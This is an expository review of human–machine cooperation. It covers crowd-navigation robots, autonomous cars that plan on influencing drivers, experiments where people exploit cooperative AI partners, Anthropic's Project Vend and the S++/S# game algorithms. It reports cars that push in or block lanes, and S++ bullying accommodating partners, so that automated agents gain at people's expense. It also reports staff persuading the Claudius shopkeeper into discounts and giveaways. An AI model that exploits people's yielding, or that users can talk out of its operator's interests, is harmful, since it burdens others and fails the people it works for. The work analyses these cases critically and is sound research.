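where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. When two paths stay far apart the term is close to 1 and changes nothing. When they meet it falls to 1 − α. Combinations of paths that end in a collision therefore become improbable, and combinations in which somebody moves out of the way become more probable by comparison.

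Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are walking towards each other, they collide only if both go straight on, and α is 0.99. Judging only by past movement, the pedestrian has an 80 per cent chance of going straight on. The robot has a 90 per cent chance, based on its own goal.

| Robot | Pedestrian | Separate forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Straight on | 72% | 3% |
| Straight on | Steps aside | 18% | 63% |
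| Steps aside | Straight on | 8% | 28% |
| Steps aside | Steps aside | 2% | 7% |

The robot picks the most probable combination, here the one in which the pedestrian steps aside, and takes the first step of its part in it. Then it measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation. The method can also make the robot yield. If its goal had given it only an even chance of going straight on, the most probable combination would have been the one in which the robot steps aside.

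In this example, predicted cooperation rises from 20 per cent to 96 per cent once the robot goes straight on. The whole increase comes from an assumption built into ψ, that people avoid collisions with a robot as they do with each other, and not from observing how people treat robots. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast presumably does not describe people's behaviour correctly. Frequent replanning limits the harm, because the robot takes only one step before it looks again.

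*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an experiment in which a robot avatar and 234 online participants divided up the stops on a route. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, but people inevitably departed from it. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after every stop than when it kept to the original plan.

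### What happened in a real crowd

Trautman and colleagues tested joint prediction in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a wheeled robot crossed 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the drinks machines. Signs at the doors warned diners about the robot and the filming, but nobody told them how to behave. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. The safety figures therefore count emergency stops, not collisions.

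| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 80 | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one known goal per person | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, several possible goals per person | 108 | 21 | 19% |

The planner with separate predictions directed the robot along the walls to avoid people, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A fourth planner drove the robot straight towards the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe for the next half second. It was always safe, but at densities above 0.55 people per square metre the robot stopped moving forward. At most densities, the planner with joint prediction and several possible goals got the robot across nearly as quickly as a human operator did by remote control.

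The threefold difference between the first and last rows overstates the benefit, because the joint planner made more of its runs when the cafeteria was quiet. Its results at each density imply that about 32 per cent of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of densities as the planner with separate predictions, which is still half that planner's rate. On the same adjustment, about 42 per cent of runs would have been unsafe for the simpler joint planner, which had a cruder model of where each person was going. It still did better than the planner that predicted individuals well but ignored cooperation, as Trautman and Krause's argument implies. All the planners failed regularly at more than 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

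People can make room only for a robot they notice. The first version of Trautman and colleagues' robot carried a camera and a laptop at about waist height, and diners could hardly see it in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet computer for a face, and people responded well. An operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which the researchers think probably influenced the crowd. Some diners may have been making room for the operator, so the trials do not establish how often people would step aside for a robot on its own.

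One diner blocked the robot instead of making room. While the robot was turning on the spot to find a clear path, the diner worked out what it was doing and moved round with it, always staying in front. The researchers found this funny and called it the robot dance. A robot that counts on cooperation does no better than one that doesn't when someone enjoys blocking its way.

Later planners have reduced freezing by other means. *Frozone* (2020) computes the zone in which a robot is likely to freeze and get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. Robots using it froze less often than those using the methods it was compared with, but its developers concede that it cannot prevent freezing entirely without human cooperation.

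### Planning on a driver's response

On the road, the equivalent of the frozen robot is a car that never gets to merge onto a motorway, or that sits at a four-way stop while everyone else goes. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, approached this by treating the other driver's behaviour as something that the car's own move would change. The car chooses its sequence of actions, u_R, to maximise its own reward:

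u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars, and u_H*(u_R) is what the human driver will do if the car does u_R. The car predicts this response by assuming that the driver takes its plan as fixed and does whatever is best for themselves:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The driver's reward, R_H, is a weighted sum of features such as speed and the distance to other cars and the edge of the road. The researchers estimated the weights from recorded driving, choosing the values that made the recorded choices most probable. The car carries out the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again.

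This is a deliberate simplification, because in a full game the driver would also be trying to influence the car. Dragan, a co-author of the paper, gives three reasons for not solving that game: it takes too much computation, it usually has many equilibria with no way to tell which one the driver has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

The assumption of a fixed plan strongly affects how the car drives. In the game of chicken, a driver's best reply to a car that is going to push on is to yield, so a car that cares only about its own points will always push on. This works even if the driver has no goodwill and only wants to avoid a crash. But the driver must see the car in time, be able to brake, and believe that the car will not brake first.

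The car in the 2016 work learned to merge in front of a human driver, expecting the driver to slow down. When it treated the driver as a moving obstacle instead, it planned conservatively and merged behind, as Sadigh and colleagues show on a poster. The car also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. At a four-way stop, where its reward was higher if the person went first, it backed up slightly, which made it safer for the person to go. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. The same method led the car to cut in or give way, depending on what the designers had rewarded.

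Dragan reports that a car in a driving simulator earned significantly more reward through people's responses to it than when it treated them as obstacles. That reward measures only the benefit to the car, so it doesn't show whether the other drivers were worse off. In a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". Such a car can drive safely and still exploit other drivers if it never makes room for them.

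Drivers also differ, and a car that has learned the average driver's reward may meet a driver who is looking at a phone. Sadigh and colleagues' poster includes a later method that gives the car an additional reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. Such a car can edge towards the lane, see how the driver reacts and then decide whether to merge. This serves as a trial encounter, and is much safer than discovering the driver's type halfway through a merge.

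### The bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real into Castro Street. It had moved towards the kerb in a wide right-hand lane, where sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. To get past them, it had to move back towards the centre of the lane. It let a few cars go by, then started to move out while a bus was approaching from behind.

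The test driver saw the bus in the left mirror but believed it would stop or slow down, according to the accident report Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016). The bus did neither. The car was moving at 2 miles per hour and the bus at 15 when the car's left front fender struck the side of the bus, DW reported. Nobody was hurt, but the collision damaged the car's fender, a front wheel and a sensor.

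Google accepted some responsibility, since there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. In its monthly report, it said the bus driver had probably assumed the car would stay put, and called the event a normal misunderstanding like those human drivers have every day. It then changed the software so that its cars would "more deeply understand" that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield.

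The change suggests that the software had treated buses too much like other vehicles. A forecast based on all traffic can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for buses, which are heavy, carry standing passengers and run on a timetable. With the fix, the software predicts that large vehicles will yield less often, but it doesn't account for other, still unidentified groups of drivers who yield less than average.

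The break-even rate is also very high because the stakes are. If a collision with a bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for the bus to pass, moving out is worthwhile only when the chance that the bus will yield exceeds 99.9 per cent. Few predictions that a driver will yield justify that much confidence. The test driver was there to catch the software's mistakes, but also expected the bus to yield and so did not take control. A human supervisor offers little protection when the software makes a mistaken prediction that most people would also make.

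### Drivers who learn to stop yielding

The bus driver failed to yield once, but a planner like the one Sadigh and colleagues developed has a further weakness, because it predicts the same response every time it makes the same move. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) tested whether people keep responding as predicted. Participants repeatedly encountered an automated car that used an existing game-theoretic planner to make them slow down. Online participants chose whether to yield or pass in three driving scenarios, and 30 others drove in person.

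The online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first. The in-person drivers got significantly further along the lane, so the car was slowing them down less. At the roundabout, people rarely yielded even at the start, possibly because they thought they had right of way. So the planner's forecast was roughly right in some places when the experiment began, and became wrong because the car kept acting on it.

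Under the chicken payoffs, this can quickly turn a winning strategy into a losing one. Suppose that 69 per cent of drivers yield at first, the rate in the experiment with human partners, and that every push makes the next driver 5 percentage points less likely to yield. Pushing on is the better choice only while more than 40 per cent yield. By the seventh push the rate is 39 per cent, but a car with a fixed model of drivers keeps pushing because its forecast is still 69 per cent.

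Drivers who pass such a car are refusing to keep giving way when it gives them nothing in return, much as conditional cooperators stop contributing when others don't contribute, so they aren't exploiting the car. Real drivers might also yield for longer than the participants did, since real drivers could be hurt and the participants risked nothing in a simulation.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), the full version of this work, gives the robot a model of people whose strategies can change. The robot assigns probabilities to the strategies a person might be following, such as defensive or aggressive driving, and to the ways its own actions might change that strategy. It then chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. In the chicken example, such a car might let some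 drivers through so that others would keep yielding. Sagheb and colleagues tested the approach with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car. Over more than 25 encounters, it maintained its influence better than earlier methods.

Those are small groups, and the result raises a question about what the designers should want. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in the person's behaviour that raises the robot's reward. Their model includes the person's reward, but influence can count as successful even if it leaves the person worse off. A driver who stops yielding after several unwelcome merges is defending their place on the road, and a car that learns to prevent this removes the only penalty it faced for pushing in. If delaying the other driver lowered the car's reward, the same planner would have an incentive to keep the driver's cooperation by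 cooperating in return.

### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

Cars that yield too readily create the opposite problem. Sagheb and colleagues note that people may drive aggressively around a car that always yields. They also cite earlier research in which people formed new expectations about how closely they could follow other vehicles as automated cars became more common, and placed more of the responsibility for avoiding incidents on those cars.

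*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the interaction between pedestrians and drivers as a version of the game of chicken. A pedestrian at a crossing without a signal can step out or wait, and an approaching driver can stop or keep going. Most drivers would stop for someone already in the road, but the pedestrian can't be certain that this one will, because the driver may be distracted, drunk or in a hurry. That small doubt makes many pedestrians wait, which lets traffic flow.

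If being hit is 10,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting for the car to pass, stepping out is worth the risk only when fewer than one driver in 10,000 would fail to stop. The pedestrian therefore waits if one in 1,000 human drivers would fail, but steps out every time if an automated car practically never fails, and the car can't prevent this. Its makers could make pedestrians less sure that it will stop by programming it to drive on occasionally, but it would then hit people to avoid delays.

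Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity around cars designed to avoid risk. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), written for a general audience, he imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050, despite earlier promises that automated cars would nearly eliminate congestion. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, he also sees a possible benefit, because automated cars may help shift cities towards neighbourhoods designed for pedestrians. He also thinks the cars' strategic disadvantage in urban traffic may slow their adoption.

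Whether pedestrians are exploiting an automated car depends on who should have gone first. Where the law gives pedestrians priority at a crossing, someone who steps out is exercising a right that impatient drivers had made dangerous to use. Someone who walks out mid-block because the car is bound to stop benefits by delaying the passengers. Millard-Ball's model predicts more of both behaviors, and counting how often people step out in front of automated cars would not distinguish between them.

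The prediction depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that, while automated cars are being introduced gradually, people may be unable to tell them from other cars and may keep waiting until they are sure they have been seen. In the numerical example, stepping out benefits pedestrians from the first automated car onwards if the two kinds of car look different, but only once more than 90 per cent of cars are automated if they look alike. Conspicuous roof sensors remove this protection by making automated cars easy to recognise.

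Pedestrians must also learn how the cars behave, and they are good at this. *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in Scientific American, describes a street in Rome where tourists hesitate and then dash through the traffic, while residents cross calmly because they know what to expect of the drivers. A fleet of cars that all run the same software is easier to learn than a city of individual drivers, because whatever works on one car works on all of them.

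The crossing game is a model, and evidence from real encounters is mixed. In the cafeteria, most people let the robot through often enough for joint prediction to work, but one person blocked it for fun. In the driving simulations, people stopped yielding to a car that pushed, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat a car that always gives way. People often betrayed an AI system in Karpus and colleagues' trust game, but they had no reason to fear it. A pedestrian who wrongly assumes that a car will stop could be killed, and fear of this may keep people on the kerb long after the average car has become safe to step in front of.

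To measure the effect on a street, researchers would have to compare how people treat the same car, driven the same way, with and without a visible driver. They would also have to repeat the comparison over months, because Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have learned that the car always stops, not people who are still unfamiliar with it.

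## Why people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate

People cooperate less often with machines than with each other, a gap known as the machine penalty. They may distrust machines and defect to protect themselves, or they may expect a machine to cooperate and take advantage of it, which Karpus and colleagues call algorithm exploitation. These explanations are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, since a driver who refuses to make room for a driverless car could be acting for either reason.

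A designer needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedy for distrust would make exploitation worse. A public record of reliable cooperation should win over people who distrust machines, but people who exploit machines would learn from the same record that defecting is safe.

### Asking people what they expect

Karpus and colleagues had some reason to expect distrust. In earlier research, people had mistrusted forecasting programs even after watching them make better predictions than their own. To test both explanations, they ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Each person played one game, once, for real money, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI system. The AI cooperated at the rate people had shown in the same role. In eight of the experiments, participants also predicted what their partner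 would do. The first four gave these results:

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first mover | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second mover | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

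None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The second movers in the trust game provide the clearest test, because their partner had already cooperated and they had no reason left for distrust. Two thirds of them still betrayed the AI for an extra 60 cents. First movers had no such opportunity, because if they expected cooperation, cooperating was also their most profitable choice. They cooperated with the AI as readily as with a person, though perhaps for different reasons. Across the games, people who cooperated with the AI were more likely to cite self-interest, while people who cooperated with a human were more likely to cite mutual benefit.

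In the game of chicken, distrust of the AI should have made participants yield to it more often than to humans, to avoid a crash, but they yielded less often.

Distrust could explain part of the 13-point gap in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since slightly fewer people expected cooperation from the AI than from a human. If people had cooperated with the AI as often as they did with humans of whom they had the same expectations, 45 per cent would have cooperated with it instead of 36. Expectations therefore account for about 4 points of the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from people who expected the AI to cooperate and defected on it.

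The evidence from the trust game is much stronger than that from the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. In a two-tailed test, the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the gap in the trust game would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

Four more experiments, with 636 people, repeated the trust game and the game of chicken with different descriptions of the AI. People again exploited the AI in the trust game. In chicken they yielded more often than before, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

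The ninth experiment used the game of reciprocity, in which the second player can do the first a favour. Of the first players paired with an AI, 91 per cent made an opening move that relied on this favour. Among those who received it, 22 per cent shared the four stars equally with the AI, compared with 43 per cent when the favour came from a person.

### Whether people just want to beat machines

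The results so far would also make sense if people simply wanted to finish ahead of a machine. In the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than they would by cooperating and also more than the other player, so researchers cannot tell from the choice which of the two the player wanted.

The stag hunt helps show whether people mainly want to beat the AI, because a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead but gives up 50 points to do so. Somebody who cared most about beating the AI would accept that loss, but 91 per cent of those who expected the AI to cooperate also cooperated, compared with 98 per cent of those who expected a human to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues attributed the small difference to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

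With about 100 people in each group, the overall gap in the stag hunt could be anywhere from 5 points in the AI's favour to 16 points against it. People may therefore have a mild wish to win or some mild distrust of the AI, but neither could plausibly be strong enough to produce the 41-point gap among second movers in the trust game.

Karpus and colleagues also considered whether people treat machines as they treat human outsiders. Earlier research found that people cooperate less with members of other groups, mainly because they expect less cooperation from them. This explanation again relies on distrust, so it doesn't fit people who expected the AI to cooperate.

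### Guilt, and a different result in Japan

After each game, participants rated how they felt about the outcome. In the game of reciprocity, people who had kept all four stars felt significantly less guilty when the victim was an AI. The same difference appeared in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, and those who had exploited an AI rated theirs at 0.7.

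This fits the theory that guilt helps enforce norms between people but does so much less when the partner is a machine. But 1.5 out of 6 is not much guilt either. The people who would have felt worst about cheating a human probably didn't do it, so the average doesn't include them. And because participants rated their feelings after the game, some may have adjusted those feelings to fit what they had already done.

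The 2025 cross-country study strengthens the case that guilt matters. Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions translated from the American experiments. They had predicted that people in both countries would exploit machines, though possibly less in Japan.

| Share who cooperated | With a human | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second mover, United States | 75% | 34% |
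| Trust game, second mover, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese second movers returned the AI's trust far more often than Americans did, although fewer of them had expected it to cooperate (70 per cent against 83). As a result, a machine that moves first would earn more than the safe option's 30 points by trusting people in Japan (about 39 on average) but less in the United States (about 24).

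People in Japan who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5, and they felt about as guilty about exploiting a human. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have emotions, worry more about their reputation, or more readily imagine a human behind the machine. They did not test these explanations, and the link between guilt and behaviour is only a correlation.

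The data from Karpus and colleagues cannot establish their abstract's claim that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. When they pooled both games, 69 per cent of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61 per cent with the AI. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, but it comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could easily have been due to chance. The experiments also compared online workers in just two countries, so they cannot show that culture, rather than something like economic circumstances, made the difference.

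### When the machine plays for a person

In the main American experiments and in Japan, no person lost out when a participant betrayed the AI. Outside the laboratory, a machine usually works for someone. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which an artificial agent played as a human would and on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person in one-off games, but cooperated with it less in games with a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also recorded what participants expected, and found that those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an agent than a human.

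The one-off result may conflict only slightly with the 13-point gap found in 2021. The margin of error around that gap runs from about zero to 27 points, so the true gap could be quite small. The strongest evidence from 2021 also came from second movers who already knew that the AI had cooperated, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous choices don't know what the other has chosen. The human beneficiary may matter too, since cheating the agent meant cheating a person.

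A much larger experiment suggests that the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear when the machine plays on behalf of a real person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which an early version of ChatGPT could make the partner's decision. The partner was a real participant who received whatever ChatGPT earned or lost. In most of the experiment, people made each choice twice, once in case the partner decided and once in case ChatGPT did.

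| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: trusted the other side | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: units returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: units offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In the coordination game, both players earn more if they name the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and neither gets anything if the other player rejects the split.

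The gap in the prisoner's dilemma was 7 points. An experiment that compares two separate groups needs about 800 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that small, several times the size of the groups in the 2021 experiments. Dvorak and colleagues could detect it because some 1,900 people each made both choices. But asking someone first about a person and then about ChatGPT encourages them to think that the two deserve different treatment, which may explain some of the gap.

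Distrust also plays a larger role in these results. Participants trusted ChatGPT 12 percentage points less often than a person, whereas first movers in the American trust game had trusted the AI slightly more often. The gap also appeared in the stag hunt and the coordination game, where nobody can profit by letting a cooperative partner down. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. Prior experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the effect.

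Part of this distrust was mistaken. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the trust game it often trusted others but returned little, so people had reason to doubt that it would repay them.

Distrust cannot explain why participants returned less to ChatGPT than to a human in the trust game, because they decided how much to return on the assumption that ChatGPT had already trusted them. They returned only 8 per cent less, a small effect compared with the American experiments, in which the share of people who returned trust fell by more than half. On average, participants still returned more than the 2 units the sender had risked, whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them.

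Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. Dvorak and colleagues named a real product and put a person's earnings at stake, and their participants resembled the United Kingdom's population in age, gender and education. Karpus and colleagues told most participants that the AI's developers were making it sensitive to outcomes much as people are, which may have raised expectations of it. Neither study varied all of these features, but the relative importance of distrust and exploitation probably depends on what people know about the machine and whom it serves.

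Dvorak and colleagues found no drop when people could not tell who was deciding. In some groups, partners could secretly hand a decision to ChatGPT, and did so 41 per cent of the time. Participants expected this to be common but treated these unknown partners the same way they treated people.

### What repetition adds

Many machines interact with the same people repeatedly, and people cooperate less with algorithms than with humans in repeated games. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, had 1,847 people play prisoner's dilemmas that could end after any round. Participants knew whether they were playing with a person, an algorithm that copied the recorded choices of earlier human players, or an algorithm trained to maximise its own earnings. They cooperated less with the algorithm that imitated humans than with humans, and less still with the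 one that maximised its earnings. This held whether the chance of another round was 40, 55 or 85 per cent.

The difference can't be only because repetition magnifies a small initial gap, with one defection provoking another. Blonski and colleagues mainly compared the opening rounds of each new game, before the partner had done anything in it. But by then participants had played several earlier games, so they may have learned from experience how far they could go.

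A small experiment in the Netherlands suggests distrust as an explanation. In *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023), 101 people played long trust games, alternating between the two roles. They all played with the same algorithm, but one group believed it was the experimenter. That group trusted its partner 43 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent in a group that knew it faced an algorithm. People also repaid the algorithm less often (20 per cent against 34), but with some 30 people in each group, the difference in repayment could be due to chance. Participants played for points that had no value, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to a real temptation. Both trust and repayment declined faster with the algorithm than with the supposed person.

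Fear of retaliation normally helps keep people cooperative in repeated games. Someone who thinks a program will not take offence or bear a grudge has less reason to hold back. This would explain why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a gap only in repeated games, though that belief would be wrong about an agent that plays as humans do.

### Talking a shopkeeper into discounts

In the laboratory games, participants could only respond to the machine's choices. If a machine understands language, people can also talk it into being more generous.

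Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how customers took advantage of an AI shopkeeper in the spring of 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Staff called the shopkeeper Claudius and persuaded it over the office messaging system to issue numerous discount codes. Others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted. According to Anthropic, it also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked whether a 25 per cent staff discount made sense if 99 per cent of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point, but it did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

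Some of the losses had nothing to do with exploitation. According to passages of Anthropic's account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Claudius, in its enthusiasm for metal cubes, offered prices without doing any research and sold some items below cost. A customer who pays the listed price isn't taking advantage of anyone's goodwill. Exploitation is clearer in the cases Anthropic described in December 2025, in which mischievous employees goaded Claudius into selling at a substantial loss.

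For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reported that discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, although it called the overall results mixed. The change between phases shows that customers' success depended on how the shop was set up as well as on their own intentions, but not how much of the fall the new CEO caused.

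The trial cannot measure a machine penalty, because no human ran the same shop for comparison. The customers worked for the company that built the model, knew the shop was an experiment, and could see finding its weaknesses as helpful. Members of the public might have been more restrained, or less restrained if more money had been at stake.

### Whether exploiting a machine is wrong

Arguably, none of this matters, since a program loses nothing that it cares about. Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting an AI without feelings may often be rational. In their main experiments, a second mover who kept everything earned an extra 60 cents and deprived the AI of $1.40 that it had no use for, and no person was worse off. It is hard to see what such a participant did wrong unless the machine itself can be wronged, which is a separate question that experiments on people's guilt cannot settle.

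The defence also works when the machine's owner has accepted the loss. Anthropic ran its shop to learn how an AI would fail, so an employee who persuaded Claudius to give away a bag of crisps was arguably helping. The defence also covers a customer who asks for a discount when the shop has programmed its sales agent to give one to anyone who asks.

The defence that exploiting a machine hurts nobody fails when the machine's losses fall on a person who has not accepted them. In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated and about half of the participants defected on it. At those rates, a person ChatGPT played for would earn about 3 units on average and the opponent about 6.5, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 5. That person would lose out merely by relying on a cooperative agent. In the American trust game, a second mover who returns trust loses 30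 points and gives the other side 70. If those 70 points went to a person, anyone who cared about that person's points even half as much as their own should return the trust.

Exploitation can also harm people who have no connection with the machine's owner. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their encounters may come to predict less cooperation from people and cooperate less themselves. In the American trust game, people returned the AI's trust too rarely for it to break even, so a machine that learned this would stop trusting anyone. Second movers who had repaid its trust would then get 30 points instead of 70 because others had betrayed it, and those who had betrayed it would get 30 instead of 100.

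People who share a machine that predicts whether they will cooperate face a social dilemma among themselves, even if the machine has no interests. One betrayal hardly changes its prediction, just as one free rider hardly affects a public good, but many betrayals can make it less cooperative with everyone. Anyone who condemns free-riding has the same reason to object to exploiting the machine. This objection is weaker when the machine's policy is fixed, because then nobody's behaviour affects how it treats the next person.

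People who get used to exploiting machines may also start to exploit each other, especially where they can't tell people from machines. Dvorak and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since participants gave unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. But they got no feedback between games and had little chance to form a habit.

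## What makes people return a machine's cooperation

People most often betrayed machines in one-off games where the machine could not respond to a betrayal and usually no person lost money as a result. Designers can change both conditions, as well as what the machine tells people about itself and its plans.

### Retaliation and short messages

A machine that meets the same person repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 existing algorithms for playing repeated two-player games. Only one, S++, was among the best on all six of their measures and at every game length.

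S++ first derives a set of strategies from the description of the game. The version that played people had 13. Five propose a way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Another five make similar proposals but never punish. The rest include a cautious strategy that guarantees the highest payoff possible regardless of what the partner does, and one that learns from the partner's moves.

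To choose among them, S++ compares the most that each strategy could earn per round with an aspiration level, α, which represents the payoff it currently treats as achievable. It discards strategies that fall short of α, follows one of the others for m rounds, and then updates the level:

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly α changes. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might pay each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If α starts at 3, λ is 0.9 and both players defect for five rounds, α falls to about 2.2. Taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 points per player, is now acceptable to S++, but mutual defection is still too low at 1 point. S++ therefore lowers α gradually while it keeps searching for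 an outcome better than mutual defection.

S++ also tries to get more than a fair share. When it played chicken against a copy of itself, it first tried to bully its partner and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. Against a weaker learning algorithm, it kept bullying. Its cooperation depends on the partner's willingness to resist, which a designer should know before letting it deal with unusually accommodating people.

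Retaliation alone did not get people to cooperate consistently. In a first study with four games, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues then added messages to S++ to create S#. Before each round, S# can send messages from a fixed list, such as a proposal or a threat, selected according to the strategy it is following. It also uses its partner's latest proposal to pick a compatible strategy where possible. Because its messages are based on the moves it plans to make, S# usually does what it proposes.

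In the last study, 66 volunteers played three games with each other or with the algorithm S#. Letting players exchange messages doubled the proportion of rounds in which both sides cooperated, whether the partner was a person or S#. S# had this effect even though it sent more threats and hateful messages, and less praise, than people did.

S# was more reliable than people, however. Once both players were cooperating, S# rarely stopped, whereas many people did, and almost all of them earned less as a result. Many participants also broke their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their promises and stuck with cooperation once they had reached it, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

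The computer interface hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. The study therefore shows that reciprocity and messages can produce cooperation with people, but not that they do so when people know their partner is a machine.

### Telling people that the partner is a machine

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested that question using S++ without the messages, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. Their 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or the bot. About half received true information about their partner, and the rest received false information.

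Averaged over whether the partner was labelled a bot or a human, people cooperated 46 per cent of the time with the bot and 41 per cent with other people. The bot did better because it kept cooperation steady over the rounds, while cooperation between people declined. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, whether or not the belief was true. These figures imply cooperation of roughly 51 per cent with a bot believed to be human, 46 per cent with an acknowledged human and 41 per cent with an acknowledged bot, so disclosure eliminated the bot's advantage. Late in the game, cooperation with the acknowledged bot matched cooperation in human pairs, but only because cooperation between people had fallen.

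Whether people were told their partner was a bot or a human made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round onwards, they cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. This happened whether the partner had cooperated or defected, so opening with cooperation did not remove the prejudice.

The penalty also affected how the bot played. Its aspiration level began at the payoff for mutual cooperation and fell further when people knew it was a bot. At a lower level, S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people who cooperate less with a bot can make it less cooperative too. To counter the penalty, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. Those participants behaved much like people who had not seen the message.

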